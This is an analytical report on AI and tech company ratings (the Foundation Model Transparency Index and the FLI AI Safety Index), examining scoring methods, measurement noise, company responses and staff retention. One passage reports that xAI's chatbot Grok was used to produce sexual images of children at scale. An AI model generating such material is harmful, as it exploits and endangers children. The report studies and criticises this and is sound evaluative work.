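The 2025 edition covered 14 companies and was the first assessment of the big platforms in three years. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) found that companies were stagnating on their main human rights commitments and in some cases "retreating from transparency entirely". Microsoft now led, and X, formerly Twitter, had fallen from first place to seventh. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had become somewhat more open about their governance, according to Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025).

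One possible reason for the stagnation is that companies made the easiest changes first. Publishing an existing policy takes a lawyer's time, but the disclosures still missing might embarrass the company or oblige it to change. The Chinese companies' progress would fit this explanation if they still had easy changes to make. The three-year gap between editions may also have weakened the pressure on companies.

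X fell six places after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and replaced its leadership. Regression to the mean may have contributed, but the change of owner is a more obvious explanation. An index can influence managers who care about their reputation with human rights groups, but it can lose that influence when new managers take over.

Without comparable unranked companies, Kogen's interviews remain the best evidence that the index changed anything.

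### One hundred yes-or-no questions

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large AI models that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty cover the model and its release, including whether the developer tested for risks beforehand and published the results. The other 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model and whether the company publishes a policy to protect whistleblowers.

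Two members of the team score each indicator independently and discuss any disagreement. They then send the draft scores to the company, which can contest them or supply more information. In 2025 the average company clarified or corrected its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.7 points.

The scorers' judgement adds little noise. They disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions, or about 11 per company. Settling every disagreement by coin toss would have added an error with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points to each company's score, compared with a standard deviation of about 24 for the scores themselves. The two-point gap between Google and Amazon could still be chance, but the gap between IBM and xAI is too large for that.

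Missing information is a bigger problem. For six companies that did not write their own reports, the team searched public documents both by hand and with an AI agent. The agent found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on eight. The team combined the two searches, so the 2025 scores don't have all of these gaps. But the 2023 index relied on a search by people, followed by companies' objections, so some developers may have looked more secretive than they were.

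### Why scores rose in 2024

The average score in the first edition, published in October 2023, was 37, and the best was 54. In the second edition, seven months later, the average was 58 and the best was 85. But the team had changed its method by asking developers to write reports on themselves that addressed all 100 indicators. Fourteen did, and their reports could include facts that had not been public before.

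The companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. If all of it had earned points, it would account for about four fifths of the 21-point rise. The companies published this information in reports they wrote for the index, so the index had some effect. That is clear without a comparison group, although some companies might have released the same facts elsewhere.

The effect of the ranking itself is less clear. Sending companies the same 100 questions and promising to publish the answers without scores might have produced much of the same information. Perhaps companies answered because they had seen their 2023 scores or knew that a ranking would follow, but nobody has compared the two approaches.

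The disclosures also varied in value. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they had used to train their models, which outsiders can hardly find out. Others clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data, which is useful to know but probably describes their existing practice.

### How much of the 2025 fall was real

The average fell to 41 in the 2025 edition, reversing nearly all of the previous year's gain. Both the companies and the questions had changed, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

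The four new companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, had an average score of 21.5, while the nine returning companies averaged 49. The newcomers therefore account for about half of the 17-point fall. If the companies that dropped out after 2024 had scored above average, their departure may explain some of the rest.

Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, nine were unchanged, and the team had derived the other 36 from old ones. Many of those became harder to meet. A developer could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained for. Others became easier, because a company that lacked a piece of information, such as how much energy its cloud provider used, could now earn the point by saying so and naming the provider.

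The table gives the six returning companies whose falls Wan and colleagues report. All six had written their own reports in 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Wrote its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |

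(The paper also prints lower 2025 scores for Anthropic, 43, and Meta, 28, but these don't fit its own averages.)

Harder questions alone probably don't explain Meta's fall. Amazon and Google answered the same new questions in the same way and lost four points on average, 25 fewer than Meta. Like a difference-in-differences analysis, this comparison assumes that the new questions alone would have lowered all three companies' scores by similar amounts, which may be wrong. If Meta earned many of its 2024 points on questions that the team later dropped or tightened, the new indicators would have lowered its score more than Amazon's or Google's even if it had remained just as open.

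Mistral lost 37 points after it stopped writing its own report. Stopping probably explains some of the loss, because a company can include facts in its own report that the team would never find by searching. But Anthropic also stopped and lost only five points. Its public documents evidently contained much more of what the team was looking for than Mistral's did.

Some of the decline in disclosure was real. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published how much computing power and energy it used in training and how much carbon this emitted, but in 2025 it didn't. Each edition covers a company's current flagship model, so a company can withdraw a disclosure by not repeating it for the next model. About half of the companies described the stages of their model's training and the purpose of each. This was a smaller share than in earlier editions, although the team had hardly changed its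 questions on this topic.

Companies also became less willing to take part. Only seven of the 14 that wrote reports in 2024 did so again in 2025. The change of indicators can't explain this directly, though a longer or harder questionnaire may have discouraged some of them. Of all the companies that declined that year, one said it was not an AI developer and another said its team was too busy.

We can't tell from the published totals how much of each company's fall was real. The team could have found out by also scoring the 2025 documents on the old indicators, because new questions could not have caused a fall there. This would have required up to 1,300 more decisions, but even scoring only the six companies in the table would have made their falls much easier to interpret.

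Changes in which companies are scored can also make progress look larger than it is. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had disclosed nothing about how they protected model weights by the end of 2024. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed something, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to the index. But those 13 included only two of the 11 companies that had disclosed nothing, IBM and Meta, along with four that had already disclosed something. The two figures are therefore compatible with very little change at any one company.

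### Why IBM and AI21 Labs did well

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It was the only developer to earn every point for disclosing the resources used to build its model. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of those points. Wan and colleagues argue that this wide range shows that transparency is mostly a matter of choice.

But IBM's choice was probably easier than most. The company estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, and describing exactly how it made a fairly cheap model gives away less than doing the same for one of the world's most powerful models. The developers that appear to use the most computing power are also the most secretive about it.

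The type of customer is another likely reason. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on somebody else's model takes on the model's legal and technical risks, so it has more reason than a chatbot user to ask where the training data came from. If this is right, selection can reward transparency when the buyer bears some of the risk. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, and four companies are too few to settle the question.

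AI21 Labs rose from 25 in 2023, when it was among the bottom three, to 66 in 2025. Scoring noise is much too small for regression to the mean to explain a gain of 41 points. The company seems to have worked to raise its score. About half of its points in 2024 came from newly disclosed information, and in 2025 it gained 19 points, more than any other company, by responding to its draft score. As a little-known developer, it also had more to gain from a good rating.

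Companies that put more effort into the rating generally score higher. In 2025, the seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Open companies may be more willing to write reports, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of writing one. But scores also rise when staff have time to answer the rater's emails, so they measure diligence in dealing with the rater as well as transparency.

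### Why the largest developers finish in the middle

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which leading AI companies work together on safety. The index scored five of its members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They averaged 38, and none ranked in the top three or the bottom four. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

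The clustering is probably not luck. If the 13 places had been assigned at random, the chance of five particular companies all falling within six consecutive places would have been about 3%. That figure slightly overstates the evidence against luck, because the researchers also grouped the companies by country, business model and other characteristics, and any of these groupings might have produced a striking pattern by chance.

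Amazon's record supports their reading. It came last in 2023 with 12 points, the lowest score in the index's history, rose to 41 the next year and then stayed about there. A company would do this if it wanted to avoid last place but had little interest in coming first. However, AI21 Labs also started near the bottom, and it kept improving.

A simpler explanation is that the five companies keep the same secrets and publish the same policies. All of them compete to build the best models, and several developers face copyright lawsuits over training data. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what went into their models. A company that earned none of those points could score at most 66 overall. Large companies also have lawyers and policy staff who write rules for users and advice for business customers, whether or not anyone ranks the companies. On measures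 to reduce misuse after release, four of the five scored 100% and Meta scored 80%. A company that kept its training data secret and published its policies would finish near the middle even if the index had no influence on it.

In Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, the forum's six members, including Microsoft, took the top six places out of 16. OpenAI came first on that rubric and seventh on the transparency index. The commitments cover things such as testing for dangerous capabilities and sharing information about risks, and hardly touch on training data or computing costs. The companies' ranks therefore depend on the questions, which suggests that the secrets they keep explain their position on the transparency index better than indifference to high scores does.

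The comparison has weaknesses. The other companies on the White House list included Adobe and Palantir, which are not mainly known for building large models and so were easier to outscore. Forum membership may also have helped companies earn the points given for sharing information with other companies.

Coordination through the forum seems less likely. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence for it, and the members reach similar totals in different ways. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85% of the indicators, but Meta matched each of the other four members on only 65% to 68%. Meta matched xAI, which doesn't belong to the forum, on 75%. However, two low-scoring companies will often match because neither discloses the information an indicator covers.

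If large developers keep quiet about training data because of lawsuits and competitors, the law may give them a stronger reason to disclose it than a better rank would. The EU's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of the data they train on. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 index influenced the Act's transparency rules for their models. If so, the index affected even developers that ignore their scores. But Wan and colleagues are describing their own team's influence, and one of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the code of practice that explains how companies can comply. The public summaries will first test this influence where companies have been most secretive. In 2025, developers earned on average 15% of the points for describing the size, contents and availability of their training data.

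## The AI Safety Index, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Index is meant to assess how good a developer's precautions are as well as how much the developer discloses. The quality of precautions is closer to what the public wants to know, but much harder to measure from outside. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions since December 2024, so there is now a short record of grades and of what companies did between editions.

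Others had rated AI developers before the Future of Life Institute did. Researchers scored companies' safety policies ahead of the UK's AI safety summit in 2023. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) names two projects as inspirations. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates how companies manage risk, and AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, tracked what companies did to avert extreme risks.

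### How a company gets its grade

The institute's staff choose indicators (37 in the latest edition) and sort them into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. They collect evidence on each indicator from companies' documents, test results and news reports, and send every company a voluntary survey. Outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best.

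The grades are meant to be absolute. In risk assessment, for example, the first edition defined a C as a serious effort with notable limitations and an F as no serious engagement. Each letter has a number, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 between most neighbouring grades. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. Anthropic's first score was

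(2.67 + 2.83 + 1.67 + 1.57 + 2.42 + 1.63) / 6 = 2.13

The Future of Life Institute appears to round down when it turns scores back into letters, and every overall grade in its four scorecards fits this rule. Anthropic's 2.67 in December 2025 was therefore a C+, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B−. OpenAI's 2.28 in July 2026 should be a C, as the scorecard shows, but the text of the same report calls it a C+. The scorecard also marks OpenAI as having declined from the C+ it earned seven months earlier, although its score fell by only 0.03, from 2.31, which is far too small a change to mean anything.

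Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, and the fourth is about the company's legal structure. If a company deserves 3.0 for its structure and 1.0 on each whistleblowing indicator, a reviewer who weights all four indicators equally will give it 1.5 (a D+), while one who weights the two topics equally will give it 2.0 (a C). Experts may have good reasons not to use a formula, but a company can't tell from its grade which improvements would have raised it.

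### The grades so far

The table gives each company's overall grade and score.

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
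| Alibaba Cloud | | | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | | | | F (0.33) |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies giving substantive survey answers | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The top three companies gained most between the first two editions, but much of their gain came from one domain that the institute had redesigned. In 2024, the transparency domain included lobbying, and reviewers criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing safety laws. In July 2025, the institute moved lobbying to the governance domain and replaced it with questions such as whether a company publishes its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. Google DeepMind's transparency grade rose from a D to a B. This added at least 0.31 to its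 overall score, but that score rose by only 0.21, so its average across the other five domains fell.

Later editions are easier to compare. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute kept most of the earlier indicators, replaced two security tests that it couldn't repeat on new models, and added three indicators on voluntary commitments. In July 2026 it kept all 35 indicators and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. But the review panel changed every time, and only four reviewers served on all four panels.

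DeepSeek's grades show how much such changes might matter. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute admitted that its method was "rather Western-centric", because it rewarded self-regulation and disclosure, which are less common in Chinese companies. From the next edition, it gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and added the head of a Beijing safety institute to the panel. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 and Zhipu's by 0.50. Seven months later DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55, although the summary and the Beijing reviewer both remained. Over the three editions, its grade for information sharing went from F to C− to D−. DeepSeek's openness may have changed somewhat, but it is unlikely to have changed that much in both directions within a year.

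### How much of a grade is noise

Two lasting sources of error affect the index. The institute can't verify what companies say and assumes that their official reports are truthful. It also can't assess some important precautions, such as spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

Disagreement among reviewers also adds noise, but outsiders can't measure it because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Suppose that four reviewers grade each domain and that their grades for a company have a standard deviation of 0.7, or about two steps on the scale. The domain average has an error of 0.7/√4, or 0.35. If errors in the six domains are independent, the overall score has an error of 0.35/√6, or about 0.14, and the change between two editions has an error of about 0.20.

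On these assumptions, chance would produce a change as large as Meta's latest one (0.22) more than a quarter of the time, and one as large as xAI's (0.52) about 1% of the time. But a reviewer who dislikes a company may mark it down in every domain, as some ESG analysts seem to. If the errors were the same in all six domains, the error in a change would be about 0.5, and even xAI's fall could easily be due to chance. Changes would be less noisy than this if returning reviewers kept the same opinions. The institute could settle the question by publishing the spread of grades without naming the reviewers.

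The latest report contains some signs of inconsistency. Reviewers disagreed about how to grade governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The report describes six American and European companies as pursuing military work, but reviewers explicitly weighed that work only for Anthropic.

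The grades separate the leaders from the rest much better than they rank the rest. For the eight companies in both of the last two editions, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.96. For the bottom five in December 2025, whose scores spanned only 0.19 points, it is 0.14. xAI had been only 0.07 points ahead of Meta, so reports that Meta climbed from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh make the changes sound larger than they were.

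Critics may also suspect the panel of bias. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are about the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company with excellent safety practices could decline both.

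This kind of bias probably affects the level of the grades more than the ranking. A panel that worried less about extinction would presumably give higher grades for existential safety, where no company has scored above a D+. But the leaders in that domain also lead in most of the others. Mistral failed five of the six domains, so it would come last even if the institute dropped existential safety.

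### Agreement with other raters

One way to check the grades is to compare them with other raters' results. Seven companies appear in both the December 2025 edition and that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index. The table ranks only these seven, by score.

| | AI Safety Index | Transparency index | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 1 |
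| xAI | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Meta | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The usual rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 16) / (7 × 48) = 0.71

where n is the number of companies. Two random orders would agree this well slightly less than 5% of the time. Most of the disagreement is about xAI, and without it the correlation is 0.89. xAI had answered the institute's survey that autumn but had not written a report for the transparency index, which may explain part of the gap.

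A correlation of 0.71 is higher than the average of 0.54 between ESG agencies. But some of the agreement may again come from shared errors, because both raters depend heavily on what companies publish. The first edition of the AI Safety Index also used the transparency index's scores as one of its indicators.

The overlap with SaferAI is greater still. In July 2025 the institute imported SaferAI's assessment of companies' safety frameworks as evidence for that domain. Since December 2025 the panel has done the scoring itself using SaferAI's indicators, and for the latest edition SaferAI also supplied its underlying evidence. Agreement between the two about a framework is therefore weak confirmation. Disagreement would be more informative because it would show how differently people can judge the same documents.

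The index also uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so the institute's staff had to add newer research themselves. An outside rating may depend on one person's willingness to continue, and companies have little reason to worry about a next edition that may not appear.

### Who answers the survey

Companies' answers to the survey are the clearest sign that they pay attention to the index, since they have no other reason to fill it in. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu gave substantive answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. By December 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were answering, and Meta joined them in the next edition.

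Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the number of companies taking part "shows that they care". He may be right about the discussions, but he is not a neutral judge, and the number taking part has levelled off at five.

Answering the survey is also an easy way to raise a grade. In the first edition, the institute lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if it did not engage with the survey. Now a response counts as one of ten indicators in its domain. If a reviewer weighted the indicators equally, answering would add up to 0.4 points on the 4.0 scale in that domain, or about 0.07 points overall.

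Candid answers improve the evidence even when they reflect badly on the company. In 2024, for example, xAI told the institute that it had no safety team yet, "but interviews starting", and that it did not monitor users in order to ban those who misused its models.

### Meta and xAI

*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a *Fortune* article about the December 2025 edition, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline for having some of the worst grades possible. The bad publicity evidently did not affect all three companies in the same way. Seven months later, Meta had answered the survey for the first time and risen from a D to a D+, while xAI had stopped answering and fallen to an F. DeepSeek had still never answered.

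Meta's safety framework became more detailed over this period, and its grade in that domain rose from a D+ to a C−. Given the range of scores each letter covers, this can account for at most 0.12 points of its overall rise of 0.22. Its information-sharing grade rose from a D− to a D+, which added between 0.05 and 0.17 points, some of them probably from answering the survey. Meta still improved relative to the other seven companies in both editions, which lost 0.22 points on average.

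The index is one of several possible reasons for Meta's improvement. All six companies in the first edition had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write safety frameworks. When the institute published its first grades seven months later, Meta was one of three that had not yet done so. Its framework grade rose from an F to a D+ by July 2025, which the Seoul promise could explain at least as well as the index. Legislation could better explain the later, fuller version of Meta's framework. California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, and the EU was preparing to enforce its own rules. The reviewers also noticed a change in Meta's attitude after it reshuffled its leadership.

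The pattern across companies also suggests that law mattered more than grades. All five companies with published frameworks are American or American-owned. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have none, although the institute graded them too. It had also asked the three Chinese companies to publish one. But the index may carry less weight outside the United States, and EU rules have not yet led Mistral to publish a framework.

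xAI is harder to interpret. It had turned a draft framework into a final one between the July and December 2025 editions, after the institute recommended strengthening it. This is the timing one would expect if the index had an effect, but California was passing SB 53 in the same months. In the next edition xAI lost 0.52 points. Its information-sharing grade fell from a C to a D, which explains between 0.12 and 0.22 of the loss, and the missing survey response may have contributed. The rest came from other domains. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing for dangerous capabilities and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

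They also condemned the reported use of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. This could hardly affect xAI's grade for current harms, which was already an F. The rating therefore gives a company with a failing grade little reason to prevent similar scandals.

Some of xAI's fall may also reflect a harsher panel. Over the same period, the three Chinese companies lost 0.30 points on average, only 0.22 less than xAI, and DeepSeek lost slightly more than xAI. There is no good evidence about why xAI stopped answering the survey, so it would be a mistake to assume it was reacting to earlier grades.

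### Whistleblowing policies

In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. This can't be credited to the index. The institute itself reports that OpenAI published the policy only after the press revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticising the company. Those press reports began in May 2024, before the first edition of the index.

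Later events are more favourable to the index. The institute recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each publish a policy to match OpenAI's. By December, Anthropic had shared more details and promised to publish its policy soon, and Google DeepMind had shared details through the survey. By July 2026, Anthropic had published its policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had not published full policies, but the institute credited them with sharing some details or publishing related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. xAI had not shared any details or published a policy or related material.

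One company out of four did what the institute asked within a year, and two did part of it. The timing is consistent with the index having influenced them, and the request, like Access Now's letters to technology companies, was specific enough to act on. But SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI developers and requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, so companies had to review their policies at about the same time. Anthropic's promise to publish, which it made while dealing with the institute, is the best reason to think the index had some influence.

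Developers can also change a published policy more easily than they can change how they treat staff who complain. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. They marked Meta down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Praise and pledges

Anthropic dropped two practices that had helped earn its good grades. In July 2025 the institute praised it for not training on users' data and for running the only human trial of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. By December Anthropic had begun to train on users' conversations by default, and its latest round of risk assessment included no such trial. Its grade for current harms fell from a B− to a C+, but its overall score rose slightly. Anthropic may well have made the same decisions without any rating, because user data are valuable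 and trials are expensive, though this might also be complacency, as with the top-rated teachers in Los Angeles.

A more serious failure for the index is that companies have retreated from promises to pause development if their models become too dangerous to handle. Between the third and fourth editions, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with one to consider a pause depending on what competitors do. Reviewers also found that OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements if competitors were less careful, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had weakened its own.

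One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the grades hardly reflect this. The table gives the four companies' safety framework grades before and after the retreat.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |

Two of the four companies' grades improved, and only Google DeepMind's fell. Anthropic's framework had other strengths, including outside review of its risk reports, and the panel may have thought these outweighed the dropped promise. But an executive looking only at the grades would conclude that the retreat carried no penalty. The first edition had a separate indicator for conditional pauses. The institute has since adopted SaferAI's four broader indicators, such as risk treatment and risk governance, so strengths elsewhere can more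 easily mask a broken promise.

Competition is the most obvious explanation for the retreat, since the new wording refers to competitors. The law may also have contributed. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a firm promise to pause now carries a legal risk that it didn't before. If so, the law may have encouraged companies to write longer frameworks that promise less. Press coverage doesn't explain the timing, because a company gains no good publicity by weakening a safety promise.

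In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The institute has asked for unilateral promises instead. It has told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore theirs, and their response would be an unusually clear test of the index's influence because competition discourages them from doing so.

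### Mistral's objection

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download. Businesses that use Mistral's models decide how to adapt them and can build in the safety controls they need. Mistral considers it dangerous for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everybody, and sees open models as a check on this because outsiders can examine them.

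The index puts companies that release their model weights at some disadvantage. One indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very hard to prevent once the weights are public. Reviewers in 2024 criticised Meta's release of its weights for this reason, though they also granted that open models might help prevent a concentration of power. Whether this is a bias or a fair judgement depends on how dangerous the models are. It is reasonable to mark a company down for releasing a dangerous model that nobody can recall, but a weak model may do little harm however people modify it.

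The objection doesn't explain why Mistral came last. The three Chinese companies also release open models, and all of them scored higher. Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy without closing its models, but it has published neither. According to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, Tegmark said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without a response. Mistral would have had a better case if it had used the survey to describe how its customers make open models safe.

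### What an audit would measure better

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* makes the point that the grades are averages of expert opinion and not the results of an independent audit. An auditor with access to a company's staff, records and models could check several things that the institute has to take on trust:

- In 2024 Zhipu told the institute that it watermarked everything its models produced, but it did not seem to document this on its website. An auditor could run the models and look for the watermark.
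- OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only "after some period of broad internal use". An auditor could find out how long that period was and what the model had access to.
- OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Minutes and emails would show how often this happens and why.
- An auditor could hire people to try to steal a company's model weights, which the index can't assess at all.

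Giving raters access to developers' internal practices would probably improve accuracy more than adding reviewers. Suppose true quality accounts for 0.5 of the variance in scores, practices the rater can't see for 0.25, and disagreement among reviewers for 0.25. Reliability is then 0.5. Doubling the number of reviewers would halve the variance from disagreement and raise reliability to 0.5/0.875, or 0.57. An audit that revealed all the hidden practices would instead raise it to 0.5/0.75, or 0.67.

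Audits would also introduce errors. If each company had a different auditor, some auditors would be stricter than others, as New York's restaurant inspectors were. Auditors also need the company's cooperation, and the company may pay them, which would give them the same motive to be lenient that credit raters had. The July 2026 panel raised a similar concern about OpenAI and Google DeepMind because they pay the outsiders who test their models.

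An auditor who only checks whether a company keeps its promises would also give full marks to a company that promises very little. After the retreat on pausing, some developers might find an audit easier to pass. The index can compare the promises themselves, so the two methods would work better together. The panel could judge whether a framework is demanding enough, and auditors could report whether the company follows it.

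Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. If the auditors' findings become public, the institute may soon be able to use them in place of some companies' own claims. It could also check whether the companies it graded highly did well in the audits.

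## Whether staff, customers and investors follow the safety standing of AI developers

People who work for an AI developer, buy from it or invest in it might respond to a published rating, to the company's general reputation for safety, or to a single event such as an accident. These influences are easy to confuse. For example, Anthropic has long presented itself as the most careful developer, so researchers could have preferred it for that reason before anyone rated it. The main data on staff, customers and money don't record whether people had seen a rating, and none of them isolates its effect.

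### Which developers keep their researchers

The most widely quoted figures on staff come from SignalFire (2025), an investment firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. It calculated the share of each company's hires who were still there two years later. A newer analysis by Zeki Data, a British company, covers 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people joined each of four developers for every one who left. The table compares both measures with the AI Safety Index's grades of July 2025. Google DeepMind's ratio is for the third quarter of 2026, and the others are for 2025.

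| | Grade, July 2025 | Still there after two years | Joiners per leaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 80% | 22 |
| OpenAI | C | 67% | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 78% | about 2 |
| Meta | D | 64% | 3 |

Anthropic comes first on both measures. SignalFire's figures also put the four companies in the same order as the first AI Safety Index did in December 2024, a match that has a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance. But the grades can't have caused this, because SignalFire's figures cover people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. For anyone who joined before December 2022, the two years were over before the Future of Life Institute published its first grades. If safety affected these people's decisions, it did so through reputation.

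The gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind could easily be due to chance. If Anthropic had hired 200 people in the period, its 80% figure would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. SignalFire also counted all of Meta's staff, not just those in AI, and left out xAI because it was too new. Nolan's article gives no figure for xAI either, so these data can't show whether an F drives researchers away.

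Zeki's ratios exaggerate the differences between companies because they depend heavily on growth. If a company grows by a share g in a year and a share d of its staff leave, it has to hire g + d, so

joiners per leaver = (g + d) / d = 1 + g/d

According to Zeki, research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. If all three lost 10% of their staff each year, these differences in growth alone would give them ratios of about 16, 11 and 4 hires per departure. The reported ratios imply that about 7% of Anthropic's staff left in a year, against 21% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. These rates are rough, and Google DeepMind's is probably too high because its growth has probably slowed recently. Anthropic's rate is still well below the others, though many of its staff had joined too recently to be thinking of leaving.

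SignalFire also found that moves between companies favoured Anthropic, by eight to one against OpenAI and by nearly 11 to one against Google DeepMind. If these ratios compare numbers of people, company size explains part of the gap. If one developer had 3,000 engineers, another had 1,000, and every engineer had a 1% chance of moving to the other company, the larger developer would lose about 30 people and gain about ten. SignalFire itself says that some of the gap is to be expected when a fashionable start-up recruits from larger teams.

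### Pay, shares and colleagues

SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to the autonomy it gives researchers, flexible working and the popularity of its model, Claude, among software developers, and doesn't mention safety.

Money clearly matters to staff. Meta had a D for safety in July 2025, but over the previous year two engineers joined it for each one who left, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* reports that Meta was offering some researchers pay packages worth over $100 million at the time. Meta even hired a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that emphasises safety.

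TechRepublic reports that Anthropic kept its staff even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not match Meta's salaries. Its researchers may have stayed for reasons other than money, but they also had shares in a company whose value was rising quickly. Someone who expects those shares to be worth millions may lose more by leaving than a competitor would pay.

Five current and former Google DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the recent departures: large cash offers from competitors, frustration at the company's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Other researchers disliked the shift from open-ended science to commercial products. None of these reasons is about safety. Google DeepMind's safety grade rose from a D+ to a C between December 2024 and July 2026, but its ratio of joiners to leavers fell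 from about 12 in 2023 to about 2.

Recent hiring patterns show little sign of a preference for safety among staff. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, although Meta had a lower grade than OpenAI. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Anthropic and Mistral gained most from Google DeepMind's declining share of hiring. They came first and last, respectively, in the July 2026 index. Mistral had no grade before then, but it hadn't published a safety framework either.

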